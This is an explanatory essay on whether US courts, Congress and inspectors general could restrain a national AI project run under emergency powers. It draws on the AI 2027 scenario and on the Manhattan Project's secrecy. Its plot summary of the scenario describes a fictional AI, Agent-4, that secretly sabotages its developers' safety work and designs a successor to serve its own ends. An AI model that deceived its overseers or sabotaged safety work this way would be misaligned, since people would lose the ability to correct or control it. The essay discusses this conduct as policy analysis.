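# Could courts, Congress and inspectors check a national AI project run under emergency powers?

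## How courts, Congress and inspectors check the president

The US Constitution divides federal power among a president, who runs the executive branch, a Congress, which writes laws and grants money, and courts, which settle disputes under those laws. Inspectors inside the federal agencies add another check. If a president ran the development of the most advanced artificial intelligence as a matter of national security, could Congress, the courts or the inspectors stop it, and how soon?

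The question comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and co-authors published in April 2025. In it, the US government races to build AI far better than the best humans at nearly everything, while Congress and the courts play little part. Some critics replied that real institutions would step in. Whether the critics are right depends first on what those institutions can do.

### Courts

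Federal judges can decide whether a government act is lawful and set it aside if it is not, a power called judicial review. They can use it only when someone sues, and that person must have standing, which means a concrete injury that the government's act caused and that a court order could remedy. If the government seizes a factory, the owner clearly has standing. A citizen who thinks a government AI project endangers everyone probably does not, because judges usually treat a fear that the whole public shares as a matter for elections.

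Lawsuits also take years. While a case goes on, a judge can issue a preliminary injunction, which orders the government to do something or stop doing it. The person suing has to show that they are likely to win, that they would otherwise suffer harm no later judgment could repair, and that the balance of interests, including the public's, favors the order. The last requirement is hard to meet when government lawyers tell the judge that delay would help a foreign enemy. The government can also appeal an injunction immediately and ask a higher court to suspend it during the appeal, so winning one may not stop the project.

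Judges also tend to defer to the executive on questions they feel badly placed to answer, such as how serious a foreign threat is. But a judge can accept the president's judgment that a danger exists and still find that no statute permits the response.

### Congress

Congress can forbid a project or attach conditions to it by passing a statute, but the president can veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. In 2019 President Trump declared a national emergency to build a border wall that Congress had declined to fund. According to the libertarian Cato Institute, the votes to end that emergency were 248 to 181 in the House and 53 to 36 in the Senate. They failed because those majorities, roughly 58 and 60 percent, fell short of two-thirds.

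Appropriations, the laws that grant money, put Congress in a better position, because a program without money has to stop and the president needs Congress's votes to fund it. Congress can also add a spending ban to a large bill that the president needs too much to veto. In *Binding the Executive (by Law or by Politics)* (2012), the legal scholar Aziz Huq describes how President Obama's opponents ended his effort to empty the Guantánamo Bay prison by barring the Pentagon from spending money on moving the detainees. The same method would be less effective against an AI project that private investors paid for.

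Congress has to know about something before it can forbid or defund it, so committees hold hearings and issue subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony. The Supreme Court accepts that each chamber may demand the information it needs to legislate, though the Constitution doesn't mention this power. These demands are hard to enforce. If an official refuses, the chamber can vote to hold that official in contempt, but the prosecutors who would bring the charge work for the president's attorney general. The chamber can sue instead, but the suit may outlast the two-year Congress that started it.

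### Inspectors general

An inspector general audits and investigates a federal agency from the inside. Seventy federal bodies have one by law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026). These inspectors have direct access to an agency's records and can subpoena documents, put witnesses under oath and take complaints from employees, whose identity the law protects. Their authority can extend to contractors, which could include an AI company working for the government. Most can investigate only their own agency, so a project spread across the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies would have several inspectors, each covering part of it. Congress has sometimes created special inspectors to follow one program across agencies, as it did for the reconstruction of Afghanistan, but none is operating now.

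Inspectors report their findings to the head of the agency and to Congress, ordinarily every six months. If a problem is "particularly serious or flagrant", the inspector reports it to the agency head immediately, and the head has seven days to send the report to Congress unaltered. This seven-day letter is probably an inspector's most useful tool for a fast-moving project.

Inspectors can recommend that an agency change or halt a program, but they cannot order it to. The Congressional Research Service's *GAO and Inspector General Recommendations to Agencies* reports more than 12,000 open recommendations, which suggests that agencies leave much of this advice unimplemented. An investigation of one person's misconduct can lead to an indictment, but a prosecutor has to bring it. In some cases, an agency head can block an investigation on national-security grounds. The president can also dismiss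 the inspectors of the large departments, but must give Congress 30 days' notice and the reasons.

### Emergency powers and secrecy

Emergency powers let a president act immediately in ways that ordinary law does not allow. In *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, Goitein (2025), a critic of how presidents use these powers, gives the standard reason for having them: nobody can foresee a true emergency, existing law may not fit it, and Congress, whose two chambers must deliberate, cannot always act fast enough. The Constitution grants no express emergency powers, but Congress has provided them in 137 statutory provisions that a president can activate by declaring a national emergency. The Brennan Center, the law and policy institute where Goitein works, counts 13 more that only Congress can activate. Under some of these provisions, a president may be able to take over communications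 facilities or freeze Americans' assets without a judge's approval. Modern presidents have also claimed inherent powers under the Constitution, and the Supreme Court has given little guidance on whether these exist.

Emergency powers weaken all three checks. Government lawyers can cite a statute in court, and judges are reluctant to rule that an emergency is not real. Congress has in effect approved the powers in advance, and needs two-thirds of both chambers to withdraw them over a president's veto. Inspectors compare an agency's conduct with the law, which permits much more during an emergency.

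Classification restricts information to people who hold a security clearance and need it for their work. It can block a lawsuit before it starts, because people who have never heard of a program cannot show that it injured them. A plaintiff who does know of the program may face the state secrets privilege, which lets the government keep evidence out of a lawsuit when disclosure would harm national security. Members of Congress may get a secret briefing, sometimes limited to a handful of them, but they cannot easily use what they heard to rally others. The inspectors general for the CIA and for the intelligence agencies as a group do see secret material, but the Congressional Research Service notes that their statutes do not expressly require them to publish their reports.

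### Do these checks work in a crisis?

Two groups of American law professors have given opposite answers. Eric Posner of the University of Chicago and Adrian Vermeule of Harvard think legal checks do little to restrain the president. In *The Executive Unbound: After the Madisonian Republic* (2011), they argue that a strong presidency is inevitable in the modern world and that rule by the executive has replaced the separation of powers James Madison helped design.

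*Crisis Governance in the Administrative State*, an article they published two years earlier, sets out their best argument, which is about timing. Before a crisis, legislators have no strong reason to prepare for one, because nobody can tell whom the rules would help and so nobody pushes them onto a crowded agenda. Once the crisis comes, Congress, with its two chambers, committees and several hundred members, cannot manage events from day to day. So the executive acts first, claiming inherent power or reading an old statute creatively, and asks Congress for more authority when refusing looks most reckless. Courts arrive later still and do what the two authors call "mop-up work". They took the core of this argument from Carl Schmitt, a German jurist of the Weimar period who later joined the Nazi Party, though they say they can do without his more abstract claims.

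The record after the attacks of September 11, 2001 fits Posner and Vermeule's account fairly well. Courts said almost nothing about counterterrorism policy until 2004. The Supreme Court ruled against the administration in 2006 and again in 2008, when the sense of threat had faded and President George W. Bush had lost much of his credibility. Even then, Posner and Vermeule point out, the Court gave detainees more legal process but did not order anyone's release. Their second case is the financial crisis of 2008, when the Treasury asked for some $700 billion to buy mortgage assets. The House voted no, markets plunged, and Congress then passed the core of the request with oversight provisions "of uncertain force".

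They argue that the need to win votes and be believed still restrains presidents. The public cannot see the information on which a president acts, so it cannot tell good motives from bad ones and will withhold support until it gets a convincing signal. A president who wants that support therefore does things that a badly motivated one would lose too much by doing, such as sharing power with opponents or disclosing information. Second-term presidents cannot run again, but they still care about their place in history.

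The same reasoning supports fast executive action. After September 11, another attack might have been days away. In September 2008, the markets needed a believable promise of money immediately, and only government agencies could give one. Judges and legislators knew they had less information than the executive, so on this account it was rational for them to hand over power. A president who believed that a rival country was months from a decisive lead in AI could make almost the same argument.

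Huq responds with an example from the same crisis. On September 25, 2008, after a meeting with congressional leaders had collapsed, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson went down on one knee before House Speaker Nancy Pelosi and begged for legislation. He would not have needed to beg if law were as weak as the theory holds. Huq argues that law and politics work together, because a president's opponents can use legal rules to resist and political competition gives them a reason to do so. He adds that this combination may be growing rarer and more fragile.

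Jack Goldsmith of Harvard argues the other side from experience. Under Bush, he headed the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law. In *Power and Constraint*, Goldsmith (2012) grants that presidents gained extraordinary powers after 2001, but contends that they also became more accountable than ever, because congressional committees, government lawyers, courts and the press imposed thousands of small constraints that outsiders barely noticed. According to Kirkus Reviews, he calls this the "presidential synopticon", in which lawyers, inspectors general and human-rights activists all watch the executive branch.

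His strongest evidence is a prediction he made in the spring of 2008, when Barack Obama was campaigning against Bush's terrorism policies. Goldsmith wrote that the next president would keep those policies, even if it were Obama. Harvard Law School's *A harmonious system of mutual frustration* quotes one of his reasons, that many of the policies "have already been revised to satisfy congressional and judicial critics". Obama won and largely kept them, which is good but not decisive evidence for the theory. Huq notes that the agencies may instead have invested too much in the policies to let them go, an explanation Goldsmith himself partly offers.

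Mortenson (2014), in *Law Matters, Even to the Executive*, reviewed the two books together and sided with Goldsmith. He finds that legal rules regularly make officials act against what the president and the president's voters want. He offers a cultural explanation, which is that law restrains people in power who care about obeying it, and he thinks most of those in the United States have cared.

The accountable presidency of 2012 may have depended on insiders whom a later president could replace. In a 2025 New York Times essay, which also ran in The Salt Lake Tribune as *We have to deal with presidential power* (2025), Goldsmith wrote that the second Trump administration had comprehensively eliminated the legal and customary checks inside the executive branch. He still saw a way to check the president through the Supreme Court, and a more important but much harder one through Congress, whose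 decline he considers a main cause of the problem. A year later Bob Bauer, a former White House counsel and Goldsmith's co-author on presidential reform, said that the norms of presidential self-restraint "are crashing to the ground", as quoted in Dartmouth's *Former White House Lawyers Warn About Executive Abuses* (2026).

The two camps disagree less about what happened after 2001 than about how to judge it. Goldsmith emphasizes the policies that critics had managed to change by 2008, while Posner and Vermeule emphasize that the changes took seven years. A correction that takes seven years still helps a prisoner, but it could be useless for an AI project that might be finished in two or three. Secrecy is a problem for both camps, because voters cannot punish a program they have never heard of and most of Goldsmith's watchers cannot monitor it.

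### Four questions for each case

Between 1942 and 2026, several presidents met resistance when they claimed emergency or national-security authority. Asking the same questions about each of nine such episodes can test the two views.

How much law a judge can test the president's actions against depends heavily on whether the president relied on a narrow statute, a broad emergency law or only a claim of power under the Constitution.

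To object to a president's act, someone must both know about it and have a way to contest it. That could be a plaintiff with standing, a committee with access to the facts, or an inspector with a security clearance.

The time an objection takes runs from when the government acts until it gets a binding answer. Early complaints and critical hearings do not end this period.

After a check by a court, Congress or an inspector, the government may have stopped what it was doing, continued with added procedures, or gone back to Congress and obtained permission. Sometimes it had already finished.

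## The government's part in AI 2027 and the objection to it

*AI 2027* follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose AI systems gradually take over its research. A Chinese rival, DeepCent, stays a few months behind. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) built the plot by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and wrote two endings. In the race ending, the company and the government press on, and AI wipes out humanity in 2030. In the slowdown ending, they hold back long enough to build AI they can trust, which leaves a small committee in control of it.

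### Who knows and who decides

In the AI 2027 scenario, about 250 people know everything that OpenBrain's newest system, Agent-2, can do in January 2027. Two hundred of them work for the company. The other 50 are officials: 15 in the White House, ten each at the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the federal cybersecurity agency, and five at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests AI models. All 50 work in the executive branch, and Congress does not have the same knowledge. Chinese intelligence does, through its spies in the company.

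In February, OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to senior officials because it wants to stay on good terms with the executive branch, by then the only body able to stop it. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and colleagues explain why Congress and the courts can't stop the company: "Too slow, too divided and/or deferential to POTUS, too out of the loop."

Some of these claims are stronger than others. Congress would stay uninformed only until someone leaked information, but a leak would not make it act faster or give it the votes to override a veto. Judicial deference is less certain, since the Supreme Court eventually ruled against President Bush's detention policies.

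The president in AI 2027 is reluctant to take control of OpenBrain. When someone suggests nationalizing the company, he listens to advisers from the tech industry, who warn against it, and only adds security requirements to a contract that the Pentagon signed with OpenBrain in late 2026. The requirements come too late to stop China from stealing Agent-2, and the president orders cyberattacks on DeepCent in return.

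### May to December 2027

By May, the Pentagon contract requires everyone who works on OpenBrain's models to hold a security clearance within two months. Most employees get one. Some foreigners and people with suspect political views lose their jobs or access. So do people who sympathize with AI safety, because they might become whistleblowers. Congressional committees and inspectors general depend on insiders to report problems, and this rule removes many of the people most likely to do so.

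In July, OpenBrain's American rivals realize they can't keep up and ask for immediate regulation to slow it down. The request fails because the president has already sided with OpenBrain. OpenBrain then sells the public a cheaper version of its next model, Agent-3. Outside evaluators had a week to test this version, and one found that, after some retraining on public data, it gave amateurs frighteningly good instructions for designing a bioweapon. Sixty percent of Americans disapprove of the company and 25 percent approve.

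By August, the White House thinks it will lose catastrophically to China unless it keeps going. It tightens export controls on chips and wiretaps OpenBrain's employees. The wiretaps expose the last Chinese spy, but AI 2027 doesn't mention a warrant for them. Officials also draw up a plan to take the trailing companies' data centers and give them to OpenBrain under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president steer industry for national defense. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power would rise from 20 percent to 50 percent, compared with DeepCent's 10 percent.

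Kokotajlo and colleagues concede, again in a footnote, that the seizure would be "a huge political and legal nightmare" if the rival CEOs resisted, though perhaps the government could buy those CEOs off by bringing them into the project. They evidently think that courts could obstruct the government, provided someone with a lot to lose went to court.

In September, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that the next model, Agent-4, is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals they didn't intend. It seems to be secretly sabotaging their safety work. A whistleblower leaks their memo to the New York Times in October, and Congress finally reacts by sending subpoenas to administration officials, company executives and safety researchers. Many legislators, especially in the opposition party, call stopping AI their top priority.

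The White House is frightened too, both of the AI and of how powerful OpenBrain has become. It considers replacing the CEO but drops the idea when employees protest. It also amends the contract again to create an Oversight Committee that includes government employees and company leaders. The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all use of Agent-4. Others answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

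The scenario never mentions the subpoenas again. In November, OpenBrain starts using Agent-5, which Agent-4 has secretly designed to serve its own ends. China offers large concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause AI development, and most Americans favor negotiating, but the president takes OpenBrain's advice and refuses. By December, the most powerful members of Congress are also consulting Agent-5. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that this was probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their own future.

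Congress therefore has at most three months between learning of the danger and losing the ability to do anything about it. A lawsuit over an ignored subpoena would take far longer than that. Congress could pass a statute in time, since it passed the 2008 bank rescue about two weeks after the Treasury asked for it. But the president wanted that law, while a bill to stop Agent-4 would have to become law over the objections of a president who wants to keep going.

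The courts do nothing in the race ending, and the plot gives them little to rule on. The president never declares an emergency, the plan to seize the rivals' data centers is never carried out, and the Oversight Committee rests on a contract that OpenBrain accepted. Someone who lost a job over a clearance or whose phone the government tapped might have standing to sue. But even if they won, an order to reinstate an engineer or end a wiretap wouldn't shut down Agent-4.

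### The slowdown ending

In the second ending, public pressure and their own fears lead the committee's members to vote 6–4 for slowing down, two more votes in favor than in the first ending. OpenBrain brings in dozens of outside researchers, who soon find enough evidence to shut Agent-4 off. As a result, the company loses much of its lead over DeepCent. To protect what remains, the president uses the Defense Production Act to close the advanced AI projects of the five leading American rivals and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain.

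This is roughly the seizure that was expected to be a nightmare in August. It succeeds because the president negotiates with the companies first. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain in a footnote that the rivals' leaders file no lawsuits and accept token payments for their computing power, and in return they and much of their staff join OpenBrain under a new governance structure. The scenario therefore depends on the people best placed to object preferring to join, rather than on the law allowing a seizure over the owners' objections. A CEO might well accept that deal, but shareholders might not, since they would have paid for many billions of dollars' worth of chips and would get no role in OpenBrain.

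The plot of this ending mentions the courts once, in March 2028, when the committee argues over whether the vice president's election campaign may use OpenBrain's AI. Its members decide to give both major parties equal access, partly because they expect that Congress, the public and the courts would react badly if the committee picked the next president. In September, the opposing candidate says that Congress should control the AI instead of an unelected committee. The vice president answers that Congress would be much too slow, and most of the public accepts this. Congress passes some payments for displaced workers.

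### The objection

Three critics have made arguments relevant to whether American institutions would stay out of the way like this. They are Dave Friedman, who writes a newsletter; Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI; and a blogger who goes by SE Gyges. Only Friedman makes the full argument from divided power, and he makes it against a scenario other than AI 2027.

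That scenario is Plan A, which Kokotajlo's research group, the AI Futures Project, published in *AI 2040* in July 2026. The group offers it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027 and a little of Plan A, summarizes it in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In it, an American president proposes to China that the two countries regulate AI jointly, and China agrees. Each country moves nearly all of its AI chips into data centers that the other can audit. They then raise the permitted level of AI at the same pace, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030, when it would have come without the deal.

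Some opponents of the plan reject the idea that superintelligent AI will inevitably destroy humanity, according to Semafor. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, grants that the US and China could reasonably fear uncontrolled AI, but objects to the plan's politics. The president in Plan A quickly compels the leading laboratories to comply, reorganizes their computing power, negotiates inspections with China and commits the country for a decade. Friedman argues that no real president could do all that alone, because "an election mandate is not an administrative apparatus." Private companies own the laboratories and data centers. Congress controls legislation and money, courts hear the owners' property and constitutional claims, and federal agencies have overlapping authority. The states influence energy and construction, and formal treaties need the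 Senate's consent.

Friedman also does not think that enough fear would fix this. Each government is good at only some things. China can direct companies and allocate land and power, but it is badly suited to independent audits. The United States has stronger legal institutions and more private expertise, but it is much less able to direct companies quickly. He thinks Plan A gives both countries the strengths of both systems.

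This argument weakens AI 2027's slowdown ending much more than its race ending. The slowdown ending requires the government to close five companies' projects, transfer their chips and conclude a treaty with China, all within about a year. A single determined owner could challenge the closures in court, and 34 senators could block a formal treaty. The race ending requires far less of the government, which mostly helps a rich private company continue what it was already doing.

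When many institutions can each refuse, the government finds it hard to start things and hard to stop things already under way. If Friedman is right about how American power works, the scenario's good ending becomes less likely, while its bad ending hardly changes. He was writing about Plan A and doesn't draw this conclusion himself.

OpenBrain does need some things from the government, which gives the objection a little more force against the race ending. It relies on military and intelligence personnel to help prevent further thefts, and in 2028 it benefits from special economic zones where officials waive the usual rules. Congress could refuse to fund the personnel, and people living near the new factories could probably sue over the zones. But the zones appear only after December 2027, by which time it is already too late in the story.

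Harms, writing only for himself in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, objects instead that the scenario is "unrealistically smooth". Wars, terrorist attacks, chip tariffs and sudden new laws happen, and they can delay AI more than they can speed it up. So he thinks the median story runs until about 2030 or 2031, although a loss of control around the end of 2027 may be the most likely single story.

Three more years would help the courts a lot, since they took about that long to start ruling on counterterrorism after September 11. But Harms doesn't expect anyone to avert disaster. He lists congressional regulation among the random shocks, expects officials to understand less than they do in the scenario, and finds something like the Oversight Committee plausible. He calls the race ending the only realistic one of the two.

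He also doubts that OpenBrain could keep its secrets, because AI companies have to show off their models to attract staff and investors, and employees love to talk about success. Congress would then know more than the footnote implies, but it might still not act on that knowledge. After the leak in the scenario, one American in five names AI as the country's most important problem, and Harms infers that the vast majority still aren't taking it seriously.

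Gyges doubts that AI progress follows a smooth curve that forecasters can extend, and thinks the plot leaves out the upheaval that would follow if AI replaced most office workers. Gyges also argues that the story suits OpenAI, Kokotajlo's former employer, which Gyges takes to be the model for OpenBrain. Such a company would benefit greatly if the government closed its competitors and let it absorb their staff and machines, though the competitors would then have a strong reason to sue.

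### What the authors reply

Kokotajlo doesn't defend the government he depicts, which he has described as "an incompetent government being puppeted/captured by corporate lobbyists". He has also said that his team was working on a version in which a competent government acts. That version probably became Plan A.

This explains the president's behavior well, since he takes his advice from tech leaders and sides with OpenBrain against its rivals, but it explains everyone else's less well. Nobody in the story captures a judge before December 2027, and the legislators who issue subpoenas are openly hostile to OpenBrain. Those legislators fail because they act too late, so the scenario's case against Congress and the courts depends mainly on speed.

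Alexander also emphasizes speed. In *Introducing Plan A* he imagines a basically normal world giving way to superintelligence within a year or two, and writes that even "a nimble and competent government" would have trouble responding that fast. If he is right, better officials would not have prevented the outcome of the race ending unless they had started earlier. In Plan A they do start earlier, and Alexander admits that this is because the United States is wise "by narrative fiat", while other countries have to behave believably.

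Friedman objects to this choice, arguing that a scenario meant to stress-test a policy can't simply assume the political change the policy depends on. He does credit Plan A's authors with honesty about the odds. Individually, they give the plan a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening, and they estimate about a 48 percent chance that the agreement would collapse or be badly impaired within ten years.

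In 2025 Vice President J. D. Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read AI 2027. Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. "I don't know," Vance said, and explained that China might not pause even if the US did. Gyges took this to mean that officials had learned from the scenario to fear China more than AI, while others were encouraged that Vance hadn't ruled out a pause. Vance's answer was about whether a pause would be wise, and he didn't mention Congress or the courts, either as a way to get a pause or as an obstacle to one.

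### How likely is a government-led project?

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* reports on a three-hour workshop in which six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy tried to estimate the chance that the first AI system to make AI research ten times faster will come from a project led by the US government. They had to assume that someone in the United States develops this system by the end of 2035.

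Under the organizers' strict definition of such a project, the government must decide whether and when to start and stop developing the system, acquire the finished system, and decide how to use it. A company's work would not qualify if the company kept the finished system to itself, even if the White House received daily reports and could halt the work at any time.

The participants' average answer was 34 percent, with the policy experts averaging 40 percent and the forecasters 28. Each participant also gave a range that they were 90 percent sure would contain the answer of an ideally rational and well-informed forecaster. On average, that range ran from 11 to 61 percent. Comparing reasons and discussing their disagreements barely changed anyone's mind. With eleven people and a range that wide, it is hard to conclude much more than that a government-led project is a serious possibility and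 probably not the most likely outcome.

Past innovations might support a higher estimate. The organizers had collected 35 American innovations in five categories. The government led 78 percent of the very expensive projects, such as the atomic bomb, but only 23 percent of past AI developments. If the five categories are weighted equally, the government's share is 59 percent. Most participants raised their estimates slightly when they saw these figures.

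AI 2027 would probably count as a private project under this definition. OpenBrain's AI makes its algorithm research about four times faster in March 2027 and 25 times faster by August, so the company passes the tenfold mark before the Oversight Committee exists. The 34 percent is therefore not an estimate of how likely the scenario is. Some participants expected roughly the scenario's order of events. Three thought the government was more likely to acquire a system after a company had built it, and four thought the system might arrive too soon for a slow-moving government to have a plan.

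The participants also split their 34 percent among five kinds of project. They gave 14 points to a government-led consortium of several laboratories, 9 to a single company working under a voluntary contract, 4 to a government laboratory, 4 to a company nationalized halfway through the project, and 3 to a company compelled by law. Five participants thought compulsion would become more likely if a military rival developed very advanced AI. Otherwise they saw little need for compulsion, because the companies are already trying to build such systems.

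An owner who loses a company, or has to work on the government's terms, has an obvious reason to sue, but those two cases account for only 7 of the 34 points. Congress has the most influence over projects that need its money, and one participant pointed out that a consortium might need only coordination. The kind of project the group considered most likely could therefore face no lawsuit and have no budget for Congress to cut.

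## The Manhattan Project and the secrecy law that followed it

Congress funded the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, but almost nobody in Congress knew what the money was for. The project employed 120,000 people in February 1945. By the end of 1946 it had spent $2.19 billion, according to its director, General Leslie Groves, quoted in Pry (2010), *The Role of Congress in the Strategic Posture of the United States*. Chris Wright, President Trump's energy secretary, has now called for a "Manhattan Project 2" for AI to keep the United States ahead, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project 2 is launched*.

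### Hiding the money

The Army took over the atomic program in 1942 and gave it to the Corps of Engineers. That December, a report to senior officials, now held by the National Security Archive, recommended that the president include at least $315 million for the project in his 1943 request to Congress. By Groves's account, the project instead used money the War Department already had at first, and needed new funds only for fiscal years 1945 and 1946. Officials hid the requests for those funds inside other requests.

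Most of the money came from two budget lines. "Engineer Service, Army" paid for the Corps's general work, and "Expediting Production" was for speeding up the manufacture of war supplies. A legislator reading either line would have seen a large sum for an ordinary wartime purpose.

Groves allowed each person only the information they needed for their job, a policy he called compartmentalization. He applied it to members of Congress too, according to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*. His security staff read some 370 newspapers and 70 magazines in search of leaks. In June 1943 the Office of Censorship asked editors and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy, uranium or plutonium. Most followed the request, although it was voluntary.

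Nobody could hide the building sites, though. In *Manhattan district*, a memo he wrote as under secretary of war, Robert Patterson (1945) warned of "growing restlessness and impatience" in Congress. Members had heard from constituents about the construction, along with rumors of waste and expensive housing. Many therefore knew that a huge project existed, but not what it would make.

### Truman's inquiry

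Harry Truman, then a senator from Missouri, led a committee that looked for waste and corruption in the war effort. In June 1943 it began asking about land the Army was acquiring near Pasco, Washington, for the Hanford plutonium works. Groves had Secretary of War Henry Stimson ask Truman to leave the site out of his investigations. The Department of Energy's *Harry S. Truman* recounts that Truman agreed, on the understanding that Stimson would take full responsibility for it. Patterson recalled that the committee once decided to visit the site and that the War Department refused. Truman got his first full briefing on the project on April 25, 1945, 13 days after Roosevelt's death made him president.

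Truman could have used his committee's subpoenas, or asked for a secret briefing in exchange for dropping the matter. Instead, he dropped it because Stimson, whom he trusted, told him that the war effort required it. Stimson was telling the truth, but Truman had no way to check, and a less honest secretary could have made the same request.

### The seven who knew

By early 1944 the project expected to need at least $600 million for the next fiscal year, too much to hide without help. On February 18 Stimson went to the office of House Speaker Sam Rayburn with General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, and Vannevar Bush, who directed wartime research. They told Rayburn and the majority and minority leaders, John McCormack and Joseph Martin, what the project had cost, how the science worked, how destructive the bomb might be and how it fit into plans for winning the war. The three approved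 without reservation. In June Stimson and Bush briefed four senators, so seven of the 531 members of Congress then knew about the project.

According to Groves, under the arrangement that followed, the War Department would tell Rayburn in advance where it had put the money in the appropriations bill. Rayburn would tell McCormack and Martin, and the three would tell a few members of the Appropriations Committee that these items should not be questioned.

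Those three House leaders could have withheld the money or demanded an outside scientist's opinion, a new briefing before each year's request, or a say in how the bomb would be used. Groves needed their help badly enough that he might have had to agree to some of these demands.

But they couldn't hold a hearing, ask their own staff to check the costs, or explain to colleagues why they should vote against a budget line for Army engineers. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in debate, so any of them could legally have revealed the project on the House floor, but that would also have told Germany about it. A leader with doubts could therefore either try to persuade Stimson in private or reveal the project to everyone.

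The briefing also came late. The large plants had been under construction since the summer of 1943, so the leaders were deciding only whether to finish them.

Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on the House Appropriations Committee, got further than any other outsider. Around the end of 1943, officials talked him out of visiting the Tennessee site. In February 1945, when the War Department wanted to move more money into "Expediting Production", Engel told Patterson that he would demand an investigation unless he learned more. Patterson answered that the project was the department's most secret and most important, and that he did not know its nature, although he had asked committees to fund it. The House was to debate the spending bill within days.

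Stimson and John Taber, another Republican on the committee, persuaded Engel not to object on the floor, in return for a promise that he could visit some installations. In May he and four other committee members spent two days at the Tennessee plants with Groves as their guide. They came back convinced that the government had spent the money well. Engel had got his tour within three months of threatening to speak in public, but it did not change the project, and the Army tested the first bomb on July 16.

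Pry argues that Congress played a part in the project, contrary to common belief. He says the seven leaders made it possible because their colleagues trusted them and they trusted Stimson. Bush gave a similar explanation in 1949, writing that successful politicians have to be good at judging whom they can rely on. This is a fair description of how Congress consented, but it is less persuasive as a description of oversight, since the leaders were judging Stimson's character and had no independent way to judge the bomb. Pry doubts that a more partisan Congress would extend that much trust today.

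Congress knew slightly more about the Manhattan Project than it does about Agent-2 in AI 2027, mostly because the Army ran short of money it could spend without asking Congress. In both cases, a foreign power knew more than nearly every member of Congress. The physicist Klaus Fuchs, who worked at the Los Alamos bomb laboratory as part of the British team, passed its secrets to the Soviet Union.

### Why nobody sued

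Judges did hear some disputes over land the Army took for the project around Hanford. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, the Army moved more than 1,000 people off their farms, giving them $34 an acre and three weeks to leave. But the Constitution lets the government take private land for public use if it pays fair compensation. Owners could therefore argue mainly about the price, and neither they nor the judge needed to know what the Army would build on the land.

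Nobody else was in a position to sue. The contractors had agreed to the work, and most employees did not know what their plant produced. Press censorship was voluntary, so publishers had no order to challenge. Taxpayers had no standing, because the Supreme Court had held in 1923 that paying federal taxes does not entitle someone to contest how the government spends them. The Court used similar reasoning in 1974 to reject a man's suit to make the CIA's budget public, even though the Constitution calls for a published account of all public money.

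A plaintiff who learned about the bomb would probably have lost even with a strong legal argument, because the case would have been heard in wartime and the government had broad war powers. The project's secrecy meant that no judge had to assess such an argument.

### How Congress took control

The bombing of Hiroshima on August 6, 1945 revealed the project's existence, and Congress responded quickly. Stimson had expected Congress to want a permanent body after the war, so he had named the group that advised Truman on using the bomb the Interim Committee. No sitting member of Congress belonged to the committee.

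By October the War Department had its own bill ready, which would have allowed military officers to run the new agency. Many of the project's scientists campaigned against it. Congress instead passed a bill from Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut, and Truman signed it as the Atomic Energy Act on August 1, 1946.

The act moved the atomic program from the Army to a commission of five civilians, whom the president appointed with the Senate's consent. It also made the government the only legal owner of the material for bombs. To watch the commission, Congress created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each chamber. The commission had to keep this committee "fully and currently informed", whereas the Army had told Congress only enough to get its funding. Unlike most joint committees, which can only study a subject, this one could send bills to the floor, and it became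 one of the most powerful committees in Congress's history. Congress abolished it in 1977, after years of complaints that it promoted the nuclear industry it was supposed to oversee.

Congress gained control about four years after the Army took over the project and a year after the bombs fell. This was a large change for later weapons, but it came too late to affect the decision to build and use the first ones.

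Secrecy also damaged the new law. In 1943 Roosevelt had promised Winston Churchill that the United States and Britain would share atomic research. Congress didn't know about the agreement when it passed the act, which cut off most of that sharing. McMahon later said his bill would have been different if he had known.

### Information that is born secret

Information normally becomes classified when an official decides to classify it. The Atomic Energy Act reverses this for "Restricted Data", which covers the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of the nuclear material in them, and the use of that material to generate energy. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is secret from the moment it exists, and it stays secret until an official releases it.

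On its face, the rule applies no matter where the information came from. A physicist who worked out a bomb design alone, without seeing a government document, would hold Restricted Data. The 1954 version of the act makes it illegal to disclose the data with reason to believe that this will injure the United States or help a foreign nation, and it allows the government to ask a judge for an injunction to prevent the disclosure.

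### United States v. The Progressive

The courts have tested this rule against the press only once. In early 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance writer, finished an article for *The Progressive*, a magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland and his editors wanted to show that the government's secrecy was futile and kept the public out of the debate over nuclear weapons. On February 27 the magazine sent a copy to the Energy Department and asked it to check the technical details.

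Two days later the department's general counsel called to say that the article contained Restricted Data. Officials offered to help rewrite those parts, but the magazine refused. The government sued on March 8 in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), and Judge Robert Warren issued a temporary order against publication the next day. On March 26 he replaced it with a preliminary injunction.

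A court can evidently act within a day when the government asks it to. The government had a statute written for the purpose, a named defendant, a publication date and sworn statements from experts. Someone trying to stop a secret government project would probably have none of these.

Warren acknowledged that American law presumes any order against publication to be unconstitutional and that, to his knowledge, no court had issued one like this before. The magazine relied on the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court let newspapers print a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren thought that case was different because the history described events at least three years old, the government had shown little danger beyond embarrassment, and no specific statute prohibited publication.

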